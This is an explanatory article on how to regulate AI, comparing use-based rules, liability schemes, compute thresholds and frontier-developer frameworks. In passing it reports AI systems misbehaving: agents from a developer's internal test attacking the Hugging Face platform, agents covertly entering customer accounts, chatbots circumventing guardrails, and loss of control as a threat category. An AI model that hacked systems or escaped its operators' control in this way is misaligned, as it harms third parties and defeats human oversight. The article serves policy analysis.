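# Regulating AI by Specific Risks or by Blanket Rules

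## What it means to regulate AI by risk

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, standards and official powers that control how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Most AI laws and proposals fall between two designs, targeted regulation and blanket rules. Targeted regulation imposes duties only in response to a specified risk, use or class of developer. For example, it might require the largest AI companies to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A blanket rule, such as a ban, a pause or a universal licence, applies to a whole technology or activity regardless of the risk each case poses. Supporters of targeted regulation often call it "smart regulation". Some critics think it leaves too much of the danger unaddressed, and others think risk is too vague an idea to protect anyone.

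### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Suppose two houses have equally icy front steps. The ice is a hazard, meaning something capable of causing injury. Exposure is the number of people who walk on it, and the harm is a broken wrist. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them:

*risk = likelihood × severity*

The same hazard can pose different risks at two houses. One house is a dentist's surgery with 200 visitors a day, and the other belongs to a recluse who has two. If one visitor in a hundred slips and breaks a wrist, and a broken wrist costs 5,000 dollars to treat, the expected harm is 10,000 dollars a day at the surgery and 100 dollars a day at the recluse's house. The risk is therefore a hundred times greater at the surgery.

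A blanket rule would require both the dentist and the recluse to clear their steps by seven in the morning. Risk-based regulation scales duties to the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, so it would send the inspector to the dentist. That spares the recluse some trouble, but it works only if somebody has counted the visitors and estimated the rate of falls correctly.

Estimating risk is much harder with AI. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. The formula cannot be applied in those cases. Fry also lists five tasks, taken from Black and Robert Baldwin, that any risk-based regulator faces: defining who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk is tolerable, assessing it, sorting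 it into categories, and tying those categories to institutions and resources. Better measurement would help with assessment, but whose injuries count and how many are acceptable are political choices that it cannot settle.

A regulator may also identify the wrong hazard. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich give the example of early steam trains. Authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers.

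### Misuse and loss of control

The case for targeted AI rules rests mainly on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's control, and no person intends the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a summit on AI safety, treats the two separately. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the review's categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with loss of control among the malfunctions.

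For a lawmaker, the main difference between misuse and loss of control is that misuse has a culprit, while loss of control may not. Criminal law already punishes people who break into computers or make weapons, so the open question for misuse is whether the AI system's supplier should have duties too. If nobody intended the harm, the threat of punishment deters no one, and the law has to impose duties of care on the developer or operator before anything happens. The timing also differs, because a criminal needs access to a system to misuse it, whereas a developer could lose control of one during testing. A duty that begins at the product's release would come too late to prevent that.

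This distinction is not always clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that control is lost because people deliberately release highly agentic AI systems, which pursue goals with little supervision. Those people would have made a blameworthy decision, even if they did not want the outcome.

Definitions of loss of control also vary in how much they cover. The safety report's strict definition, reproduced in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that nobody controls the system any longer and that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree and notes that a chatbot circumventing a guardrail technically counts. It also describes a scale from the research organisation Apollo Research, which runs from "deviation",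 where the harm falls below the level of national consequences, through severe but containable damage, to permanent events. A statute that used the phrase without specifying a point on such a scale would leave open whether it covered a misbehaving customer-service chatbot.

Experts' views on how likely this risk is also vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's account of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Singapore document calls the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

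### Where a rule can attach

Some AI systems can find flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, along with others that were accidental. Attackers can use such flaws to break into software, but defenders who learn of them first can repair them. Legislators could base a rule for such a system on any of five things: its use, its capabilities, its developer, the computing power behind it, or the whole activity of building such systems.

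A rule on use forbids breaking into other people's computers with the system but does not restrict the system itself, so a company scanning its own software has nothing extra to do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, favour rules on use. They consider a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks and go into many products, a poor target for regulation. The same model may screen job applicants, write children's stories and check code, and each use raises different worries. Rules written for the model itself therefore tend, in their phrase, to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". With the flaw-finder, a rule on use can be hard to enforce because the intruder may be anonymous or abroad. The safety report adds that attackers with a capable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone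 can download and run, can work offline and without any oversight.

Under a capability rule, the developer tests how well the system finds and exploits flaws, and a result above a set level triggers safeguards, such as limiting access to vetted security firms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted frameworks of this kind for their own models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these frameworks and criticizes them for containing little about who downstream may obtain a dangerous capability. Of the five places, this is the closest to the danger itself, provided the tests work. A model will score too high if it was trained on the test questions, and too low if the testers did not draw out its full ability. The safety report mentions outside parties who, by adding supporting software around some models, reportedly got more cyber capability out of them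 than the tests before release had shown.

"The model" is also becoming harder to define. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites "reasoning" models, which developers make by training an existing model much further, and research on models that would keep learning after release. It proposes attaching rules to the developer instead. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, would then have duties for everything it builds, possibly including a flaw-finding tool it never sells, while a start-up with an identical tool would have none.

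Computing power is the easiest of the five to measure. A compute threshold is the quantity of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule covers a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two examples: 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in the United States. The computation is harmless in itself, but it serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is a crude guide to this particular danger, since a small model specialised in finding flaws in code could fall below the threshold while a huge model that is poor at coding could exceed it. California's governor raised this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have used training cost to set a threshold for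 regulation. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), he raised the alternative of evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Defenders of thresholds give them a more limited role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes them as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look.

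The remaining option is to restrict the activity itself, by banning or requiring a licence for the development of flaw-finding AI, or of any AI above some general level of power. The campaign group PauseAI and *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, have proposed broad restrictions on AI development. The advantage of such a rule is that nobody has to predict which customer will turn out to be a criminal, but defenders lose the tool as well as attackers. The safety report warns that overly broad restrictions could unintentionally slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security.

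### Targeted and blanket as ends of a scale

Few rules sit at either extreme, and a rule can move along the scale without anyone amending it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends compute thresholds because they are narrow. Only a few companies can carry out training runs of that size, and only once or twice a year. The thresholds stay narrow as long as they rise with the technology, which the paper proposes. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above that threshold and 165 above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If a legislature never raises its threshold, its targeted rule will cover more of the industry each year.

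Breadth is also separate from strictness, though people arguing about AI law often confuse the two. A total ban on using AI to generate malware for sale is strict but narrow. Requiring every AI company to file its name and address with a ministry would be a mild blanket rule. So a person can want very strict laws on a few dangers and none on the rest, and evidence that a targeted law is weak does not by itself show that a broader one would be stronger.

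### Where "risk-based" and "smart" come from

Both terms are older than AI law. Fry writes that risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s in response to complaints of over-regulation, and Australia's financial regulator began to adopt it in 1999. Its best-known statement is *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005), a review that the businessman Philip Hampton wrote for the British finance minister. The review examined 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than three million inspections a year. Many of these inspections were poorly targeted. A pet cemetery received eight visits a year under the rules on waste sites. Local trading standards officers made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk businesses in 2002–03 but inspected only 60% of the high-risk ones.

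Hampton recommended using risk assessment to decide where inspectors go, with no inspection "without a reason" and heavier penalties for persistent offenders. Of the 63 national regulators, 36 already used some form of risk assessment, so he was extending an existing practice. When HM Treasury announced reforms that followed, it contrasted the "risk based approach" with "blanket requirements" in tax administration, much the same contrast as in today's AI debate. But Hampton addressed how to enforce rules that Parliament had already made, and expressly left aside whether a given area should be regulated at all. AI legislators now use risk to decide which systems the law should cover, and his figures on wasted inspections are weak evidence for that broader use.

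"Smart regulation" began in environmental policy, as the title of a 1998 book by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky. In *Designing Smart Regulation*, an abridgement of the book's closing chapter, Gunningham and Sinclair argue that a combination of instruments usually works better than any one alone. A government might combine legal standards with industry self-regulation and pressure from insurers or customers, begin with the least intrusive measure that will work, and escalate if it fails. Their model case is the body the American nuclear industry created to police itself after the accident at Three Mile Island. It relied on persuasion and peer pressure, and some plants ignored it. After five years of frustration, it turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which, unlike the industry body, could close a plant.

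The theory allows bans. The same chapter gives the example of highly toxic substances, where banning manufacture may be enough by itself. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) adds that step-by-step escalation is inappropriate where there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. Someone who believes that advanced AI poses such a risk could cite the founders of smart regulation to support strict rules from the start.

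By 2010 the European Commission was using the phrase differently, and in *Smart Regulation in the European Union* (2010) it meant managing the quality of legislation from the first assessment of a proposal's likely effects through enforcement to evaluation and revision. The Commission attached a programme to cut the cost of paperwork to business by 25%. Trade unions distrusted the idea before the document appeared. The European Trade Union Confederation said in its reply to the consultation that giving priority to lighter forms of regulation does not produce a better framework (ETUC, 2010).

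Several camps in AI policy now call their proposals "smart" regulation. Supporters of targeted rules use the word for laws that leave most of the technology alone, while other writers mean a middle course between unrestricted development and a slowdown. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reserve "really smart" for institutions that keep observing and adjusting their rules. The label is little help in telling the proposals apart, since anyone would call their own proposal smart.

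Most of the disagreement is between four positions. Some people would regulate uses, holding people and companies responsible for what they do with AI without regulating the models themselves. Supporters of the frontier AI laws in some US states would target catastrophic risks and place duties only on the few large developers whose models might cause them. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses into tiers, from prohibited to unregulated, and sets heavier duties for uses it ranks as riskier. Others would restrict the technology as a whole, through pauses, licences or a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks), because they doubt that anyone can identify the dangerous cases in time.

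## The case for regulating uses and conduct, not models

Supporters of use-based regulation want the state to prosecute a fraudster who uses AI to imitate someone's voice. They think a company should not need permission to train the voice model, because the same model can also read books aloud to blind people.

### A general tool and a body of existing law

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, published its own version of the argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). Perault notes that no single law governs how companies build computers, though people who commit crimes with computers are liable for them. If someone injures another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators do not respond by regulating how hammers are made. His main precedent is the internet, where Congress placed no duties on the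 protocols that carry web pages and email. Programmers could build on those protocols freely, and anyone who broke the law through a website was still liable.

*AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that legal analysis should focus on "the actions of criminals and the harms they cause". Its examples are all acts that the law already forbids: a property developer using AI to screen out buyers by protected characteristics, a criminal committing fraud with ChatGPT, and someone making a libellous deepfake.

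On this view, the problem is weak enforcement. Perault would train prosecutors to build cases against people who misuse AI, and help agencies share what they learn. He also accepts new laws if there is evidence of the risk they address and their benefits exceed their costs, including harm to competition.

Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, supports this approach even though OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July 2026. In a September interview with Politico, which Townhall quoted at length, he said that "a lot of the legal frameworks are already here" for cyberattacks and that the task was to enforce and adapt them. His opinion carries some weight because a victim has good reason to ask for more protection. But his company depends on open models, whose developers would bear much of the burden of rules on development, and he told the interviewer that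 he was neither a judge nor a policymaker.

That cost is also part of the argument. Perault writes that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, and a start-up cannot. Developers of open-weight models also cannot see or stop what people do with a model after downloading it. If the law required them to prevent misuse, the only sure way to comply would be not to publish. Speakers on *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast from the same venture firm, a16z, contend that uncertainty about the rules is already discouraging open releases. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that established firms can profit from rules that raise their rivals' costs, and it suspects this motive in OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who asked a Senate committee for a central AI regulator. Neither Perault's essay nor the center's measures the burden, though, and a legislature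 could exempt small companies, so the argument is strongest against development rules that cover everyone.

Governments have also regulated some products more strictly than hammers. The United States makes drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and aircraft manufacturers certify their designs. Legislators regulate how people make a product when one bad batch or one bad design could kill many people who had no chance to inspect it. Whether to regulate AI models like hammers or like aircraft depends on what the models can do, which changes from year to year.

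In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, the blogger prof serious (2026), a chartered engineer, accepts engineering codes backed by criminal penalties. The blogger objects less to the cost of regulation than to rules based on conjecture about harms nobody can yet assess. Such rules may block the experiments that would show how large the risk is, and the remaining uncertainty is then used to justify the rules. Engineers may also build a rule's assumptions into their designs, where those assumptions remain after the rule is repealed.

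The essay instead proposes an "observatory" with technical staff and access to data on how people use AI, along with reports of accidents and near misses. It would communicate directly with bodies that could order changes to a system or restrict a use, and those bodies could act on evidence from testing before anyone was hurt. This is more careful than waiting for a crime and prosecuting it. However, developers hold much of the relevant data, and some might not share it willingly. An effective observatory would probably need a law requiring them to report, which would itself impose a duty on developers before any harm had occurred.

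### Starting from the harm

Other writers begin with harm and reach a less permissive conclusion. In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar proposes that lawmakers first identify the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and then decide what each organisation owes to the people affected. The scholar criticises current law for dealing with one technology at a time, with no structure connecting its parts.

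This harm-centred approach differs from Perault's in whom it can hold responsible. Megan Garcia brought a lawsuit after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of a role-playing chatbot from Character.ai, died by suicide. Google and Character.ai agreed to settle it in January 2026. A law that punishes users for misconduct would not apply here, because the user was the victim. A law that starts from the boy's safety can address what the company owed him.

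The drawback of this flexibility is that the starting points are very broad. Almost any product that recommends something affects autonomy, and a developer reading "safety" in a statute would not know how much testing to do. Legislators would still have to write specific duties, and much of the disagreement about AI law would return when they did.

### The legal tools

Criminal law fits the use-based position best. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, punishes people who publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. It places no duty on whoever trained the image model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under it if they lost at least $5,000, according to Dickinson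 Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses.

Existing regulators can also police uses and conduct. The Fulcrum describes a proposed federal framework that would leave oversight to bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination at work. These agencies know the harms in their own fields well, but an AI agent that breaks into other people's servers doesn't fall within any one field. The European Union's list of high-risk uses also regulates AI by purpose, but it imposes duties before anything goes wrong.

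Civil liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can apply across sectors, and courts have already applied it to AI without new statutes. Dickinson Wright cites a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision that held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer its website chatbot gave a customer, and a 2025 Florida federal court decision that let product liability claims against Character.ai's developer proceed.

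Two American proposals of October 2026 would extend liability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. As MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out, it has separate tests for operators, who run an agent, and developers, who build it:

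- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either of them, even when the hacking offence was only an attempt.

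A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A company whose servers an agent has damaged, for example, may never have bought the agent or signed a contract with its developer.

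Both proposals would still affect developers, and supporters of light regulation dislike the approach. When Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced an earlier bill that would treat AI systems as products, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that it would set American AI back. The Trump administration has taken a middle position. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible under existing liability law, which they consider more effective than new rules. In November 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed both new proposals among the measures awaiting a Democratic Congress and a Republican president,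 a division that makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### How liability deters, and where it stops

Suppose a company sells an agent that makes payments for its customers. Each year there is a 3% chance that a fault sends $100 million to the wrong accounts, so the expected loss is $3 million. A better safeguard would cost $1 million a year and cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss to $1 million. If customers bear the losses, the company has little financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the company has to pay for them, spending $1 million saves it an expected $2 million, so it has a reason to buy the safeguard even if no regulator knows the safeguard exists.

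Lawfare argues that the prospect of adverse judgments or costly settlements can push frontier developers towards safer practices while a federal regime remains uncertain. Hawley told a Senate hearing that if AI companies expected to be liable for what their agents did, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to training them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

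The standard of liability affects how often the company pays. Under negligence, victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when nobody agrees on what counts as reasonable care in training a model. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the company's system caused the harm.

Both standards weaken when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a firm with 2 billion dollars in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing 50 billion dollars in harm, and a safeguard costing 50 million dollars a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worthwhile for society because it prevents 250 million dollars of expected harm a year. But the firm cannot lose more than its 2 billion, so the safeguard saves it only 10 million dollars a year, and it does better financially to skip the safeguard and risk bankruptcy. If the disaster happens,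 the victims recover 4% of their losses.

Mandatory insurance is the usual reply. The law could require the firm to carry 10 billion dollars of cover before it operates. If the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout, the safeguard halves the premium from 100 million dollars to 50 million. Together with the 10 million saved on the firm's own assets, that is enough to make it worth buying:

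| Who bears the loss | Amount at stake | Yearly value of halving the risk | Is the 50 million dollar safeguard worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 50 billion dollars | 250 million dollars | Yes |
| The firm alone | 2 billion dollars | 10 million dollars | No |
| The firm and its insurer | 12 billion dollars | 60 million dollars | Yes |

The cover helps even though it is much smaller than the possible harm. It would not be enough if the safeguard cost 100 million dollars, though the safeguard would still be worth that price to society.

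All of this assumes that insurers can estimate the 1% and check that the safeguard works. They can do this for house fires because they have records of many fires, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Insurers are currently cautious. Shumaker's *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker*, another law firm's guide, advises companies to check their cyber policies for exclusions and lower limits on AI-driven incidents. It also says that some underwriters may ask for evidence of controls, which insurers would have to do for insurance to improve safety. Compulsory insurance would also bring back the problem that worried Perault, because a start-up would have to pay a premium before it had any customers. A company that no insurer would accept could not operate, so the requirement would act as a licence that private insurers could refuse.

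Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) considers two supplements to ordinary liability for AI agents. A safe harbour would protect companies from some claims if they followed good practice, and a no-fault scheme would compensate victims without a finding of blame. The report favours combining both with ordinary liability. A no-fault fund would help victims when whoever harmed them is bankrupt, but it would do little to deter harm unless riskier companies paid more into it.

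Liability can also discourage a company from learning about its own risks. Ramakrishnan, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability after the fact "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern frontier AI, because the developers best placed to find new dangers would be creating evidence against themselves. Under the developer test in the Hawley–Murphy bill, a company that evaluates its agent for hacking ability and gets a worrying result clearly knows about the ability, while one that never runs the evaluation can at least argue that it had no reason to know. A court might reject that argument, but a rule requiring the evaluation would avoid the dispute.

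### The misuser nobody can find

Criminal penalties deter people who expect to be caught. A ten-year prison sentence with a one in a thousand chance of conviction amounts, on average, to less than four days in prison. Someone working from abroad with an open-weight model on a private computer may judge the odds to be that low, and someone willing to die in an attack will not be deterred by the threat of prison.

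Victims who bring civil suits also have difficulty finding the users responsible, so they sue someone they can find. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Stone (2026) points out in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that the lawsuit identifies none of those users and names only the tool's creator.

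The International Center for Law & Economics argues that bad actors will always find ways to misuse tools, and that heavy rules would hold back the AI that could help catch them. This argument is reasonable for fraud, because society already lives with much unpunished fraud and banks can improve their defences after each new trick. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a single undeterred person could do damage that no later prosecution could make up for.

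Another reply is to make the developer pay when the misuser cannot. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. Anyone who released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from downstream uses. This would give victims a defendant with money, but it would also make publishing an open model a financial risk, which use-based regulation was supposed to avoid. The framework described by The Fulcrum, by contrast, would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Supporters of use-based regulation have to choose between these approaches, and if they protect the developer, there will be nobody the law can deter in some cases of catastrophic misuse.

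### When no user chose the harm

Loss of control is even harder to address with a law about conduct, because hacking statutes focus on whether a person meant to break in. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with human intruders in mind, and that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Even the Act's provision on reckless damage requires intentional access to the computer. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed in claiming that Perplexity's agents had violated the Act by covertly entering customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle how the Act would apply to an agent acting on nobody's instructions. Delangue's confidence that present law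 is nearly sufficient therefore looks premature.

Operator liability would get around the missing intent by making whoever sets an agent to work answer for what it does, just as a factory owner answers for a machine that injures a passer-by. American law already has some of the foundations. Dickinson Wright explains that a leading summary of the law of agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company cannot argue that its software acted on its own. This approach works well for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI was running its own models in an internal test. That made it the operator as well as the developer, and a court could hold it responsible without any rule on how to train a model.

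Holding the operator liable works less well when the operator is, say, a travel agency that has bought an agent to book flights. The agency can limit the agent's passwords and spending, but it cannot retrain the model or see why it misbehaved. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Liability would then fall on the party least able to prevent the harm. The Future of Life Institute cites such contracts as a reason for its model legislation, which would place all liability on frontier developers and exempt the businesses that deploy a model.

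Regulating uses can also come too late. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use. The danger can therefore exist before there is any use to regulate. A lawsuit can only follow an injury, and compensation does little good if the injury is irreversible.

Courts can sometimes act earlier, by ordering a defendant to stop. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Altman and wants a judge to forbid the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If the judge agreed, a lawsuit about one company's conduct would produce something close to a licence for building models. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape AI development in ways nobody intended. Someone who wants to keep government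 out of model development might reasonably prefer a narrow statute, with limits set in advance, to such an order.

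## The case for targeting catastrophic risks at the largest developers

Because lawsuits come too late for a catastrophe, supporters of frontier targeting would place duties in advance on the few companies whose models might cause one. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few harms from AI would be so severe and so hard to reverse that the law has to act before they happen.
2. Those harms come from the most capable general-purpose models.
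3. Only a few companies can afford to build such models.
4. Duties on those companies leave everyone else free to build and use AI as before.

If all four are true, a legislature can reduce the risk of catastrophe by supervising a handful of companies, and a dentist who uses a chatbot to book appointments will notice no change. The argument is only about catastrophe, so its supporters can also favor separate laws on fraud or biased hiring software.

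### The 2023 argument

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made this case three years before the current proposals. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not speak for their employers. The paper defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because one of the duties is testing, which a developer has to do before anyone knows whether the model has such capabilities.

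Many AI rules and proposals at the time covered sensitive settings such as policing and critical infrastructure. A regulator of power stations knows which companies run them and can inspect each one. Anderljung and colleagues thought regulating by setting would miss some of the worst dangers, because someone who misuses a general-purpose model may not work in any regulated sector.

Developers also cannot predict everything a model will be able to do. Its overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation, but particular skills can appear abruptly, and users discover more after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers significantly. Safeguards therefore have to cover abilities the developer may not know about, while attackers keep looking for ways around those safeguards.

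The paper's most persuasive argument is that far more people could misuse an advanced model than could build one. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished one was vastly cheaper. A leaked model is also hard to recall. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A regulator who acts before a leak has one company to supervise, but a week afterward there may be thousands of users, some of them abroad.

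In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and ways to enforce the standards. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and thought that licensing the models of that year could be excessive. They added that if models became dangerous enough, a licence might have to cover development as well as release, because thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it. American law similarly requires a special certificate before anyone tests an experimental aircraft. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) listed similar duties for frontier developers, including risk assessments and security measures.

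### How far the premises hold

Danger depends less on general capability than the argument suggests. Anderljung and colleagues themselves cite researchers who asked a specialised drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper excludes such narrow systems from its definition on the grounds that people who build dangerous narrow models usually intend or foresee the harm and that existing laws can deal with them. That reasoning works for people who set out to design poisons, but less well for this system, which was meant for finding medicines.

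A rule that uses computing power to identify capable models gives developers a reason to use less of it. Wang and colleagues point to European law on genetically modified crops, which targets one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained crops with similar commercial traits. Those crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covers.

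The number of companies able to build a dangerous model will probably grow too. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that competitors commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer to today's frontier. He presents this as a reason to legislate quickly, but it also limits what the legislation can do. Duties on the leading companies delay the spread of a dangerous capability and give other people time to prepare, but they do not stop the next company from developing it.

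### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed version of the argument in June 2026. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university that trained a huge model on a donated supercomputer would be exempt, and so would a rich retailer that only bought AI from others.

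Covered developers would have to test for four "enumerated risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Automated research and development means AI systems doing research themselves, which could bring on the other three risks sooner or make them worse.

Anthropic chose these risks because the potential harm is severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term. A released virus fits these criteria best because it keeps spreading without further effort by the attacker. A biased hiring tool can do serious harm, but an employer can stop using it and compensate the applicants. Automated research differs from the other risks on the list because it injures nobody by itself, but including it makes sense if a company's models could become much more dangerous between one safety report and the next.

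Anthropic had supported state laws that require companies to publicly describe their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the new proposals, calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient" given the pace of AI progress. Under a transparency law, a company chooses and runs its own tests and writes the report, so outsiders can notice that a test is missing but cannot run it themselves.

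The framework would keep the published reports, with a new risk report at least every six months, and add independent review. Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and would then publish a review. It would have to state whether it disagreed with the company's overall estimate of each risk.

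Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist, and that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random, paid from a common industry fund. These safeguards are optional in the framework, although the scheme depends on the evaluator's independence.

They matter even more because of how Anthropic would let the government stop a dangerous model. An agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It could do so if the required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unsuitable or lacked time and access, or if the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One of Anthropic's suggested limits on this power would bar the agency from acting on its own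 assessment of the risk. Under that limit, the agency could not act against a model that a properly qualified evaluator had passed, even if its officials thought the model was dangerous.

The second part of the framework deals with how everyone else can prepare, including by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and fixing software flaws faster. These measures would still help if the next dangerous model came from a company the law did not cover.

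### OpenAI's blueprint and its September call

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, came out eight days before Anthropic's framework. The blueprint lists similar risks but also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, and gives a prominent place to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff. Developers would have to submit to the evaluation, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In the week the blueprint came out, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require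 AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman was in Washington to argue against government approval of new models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers above stated levels of computing power and of revenue or spending | Developers of the most capable models, with no figures |
| Outside check | An independent evaluator reviews the company's risk claims | A yearly audit, plus a CAISI evaluation before release |
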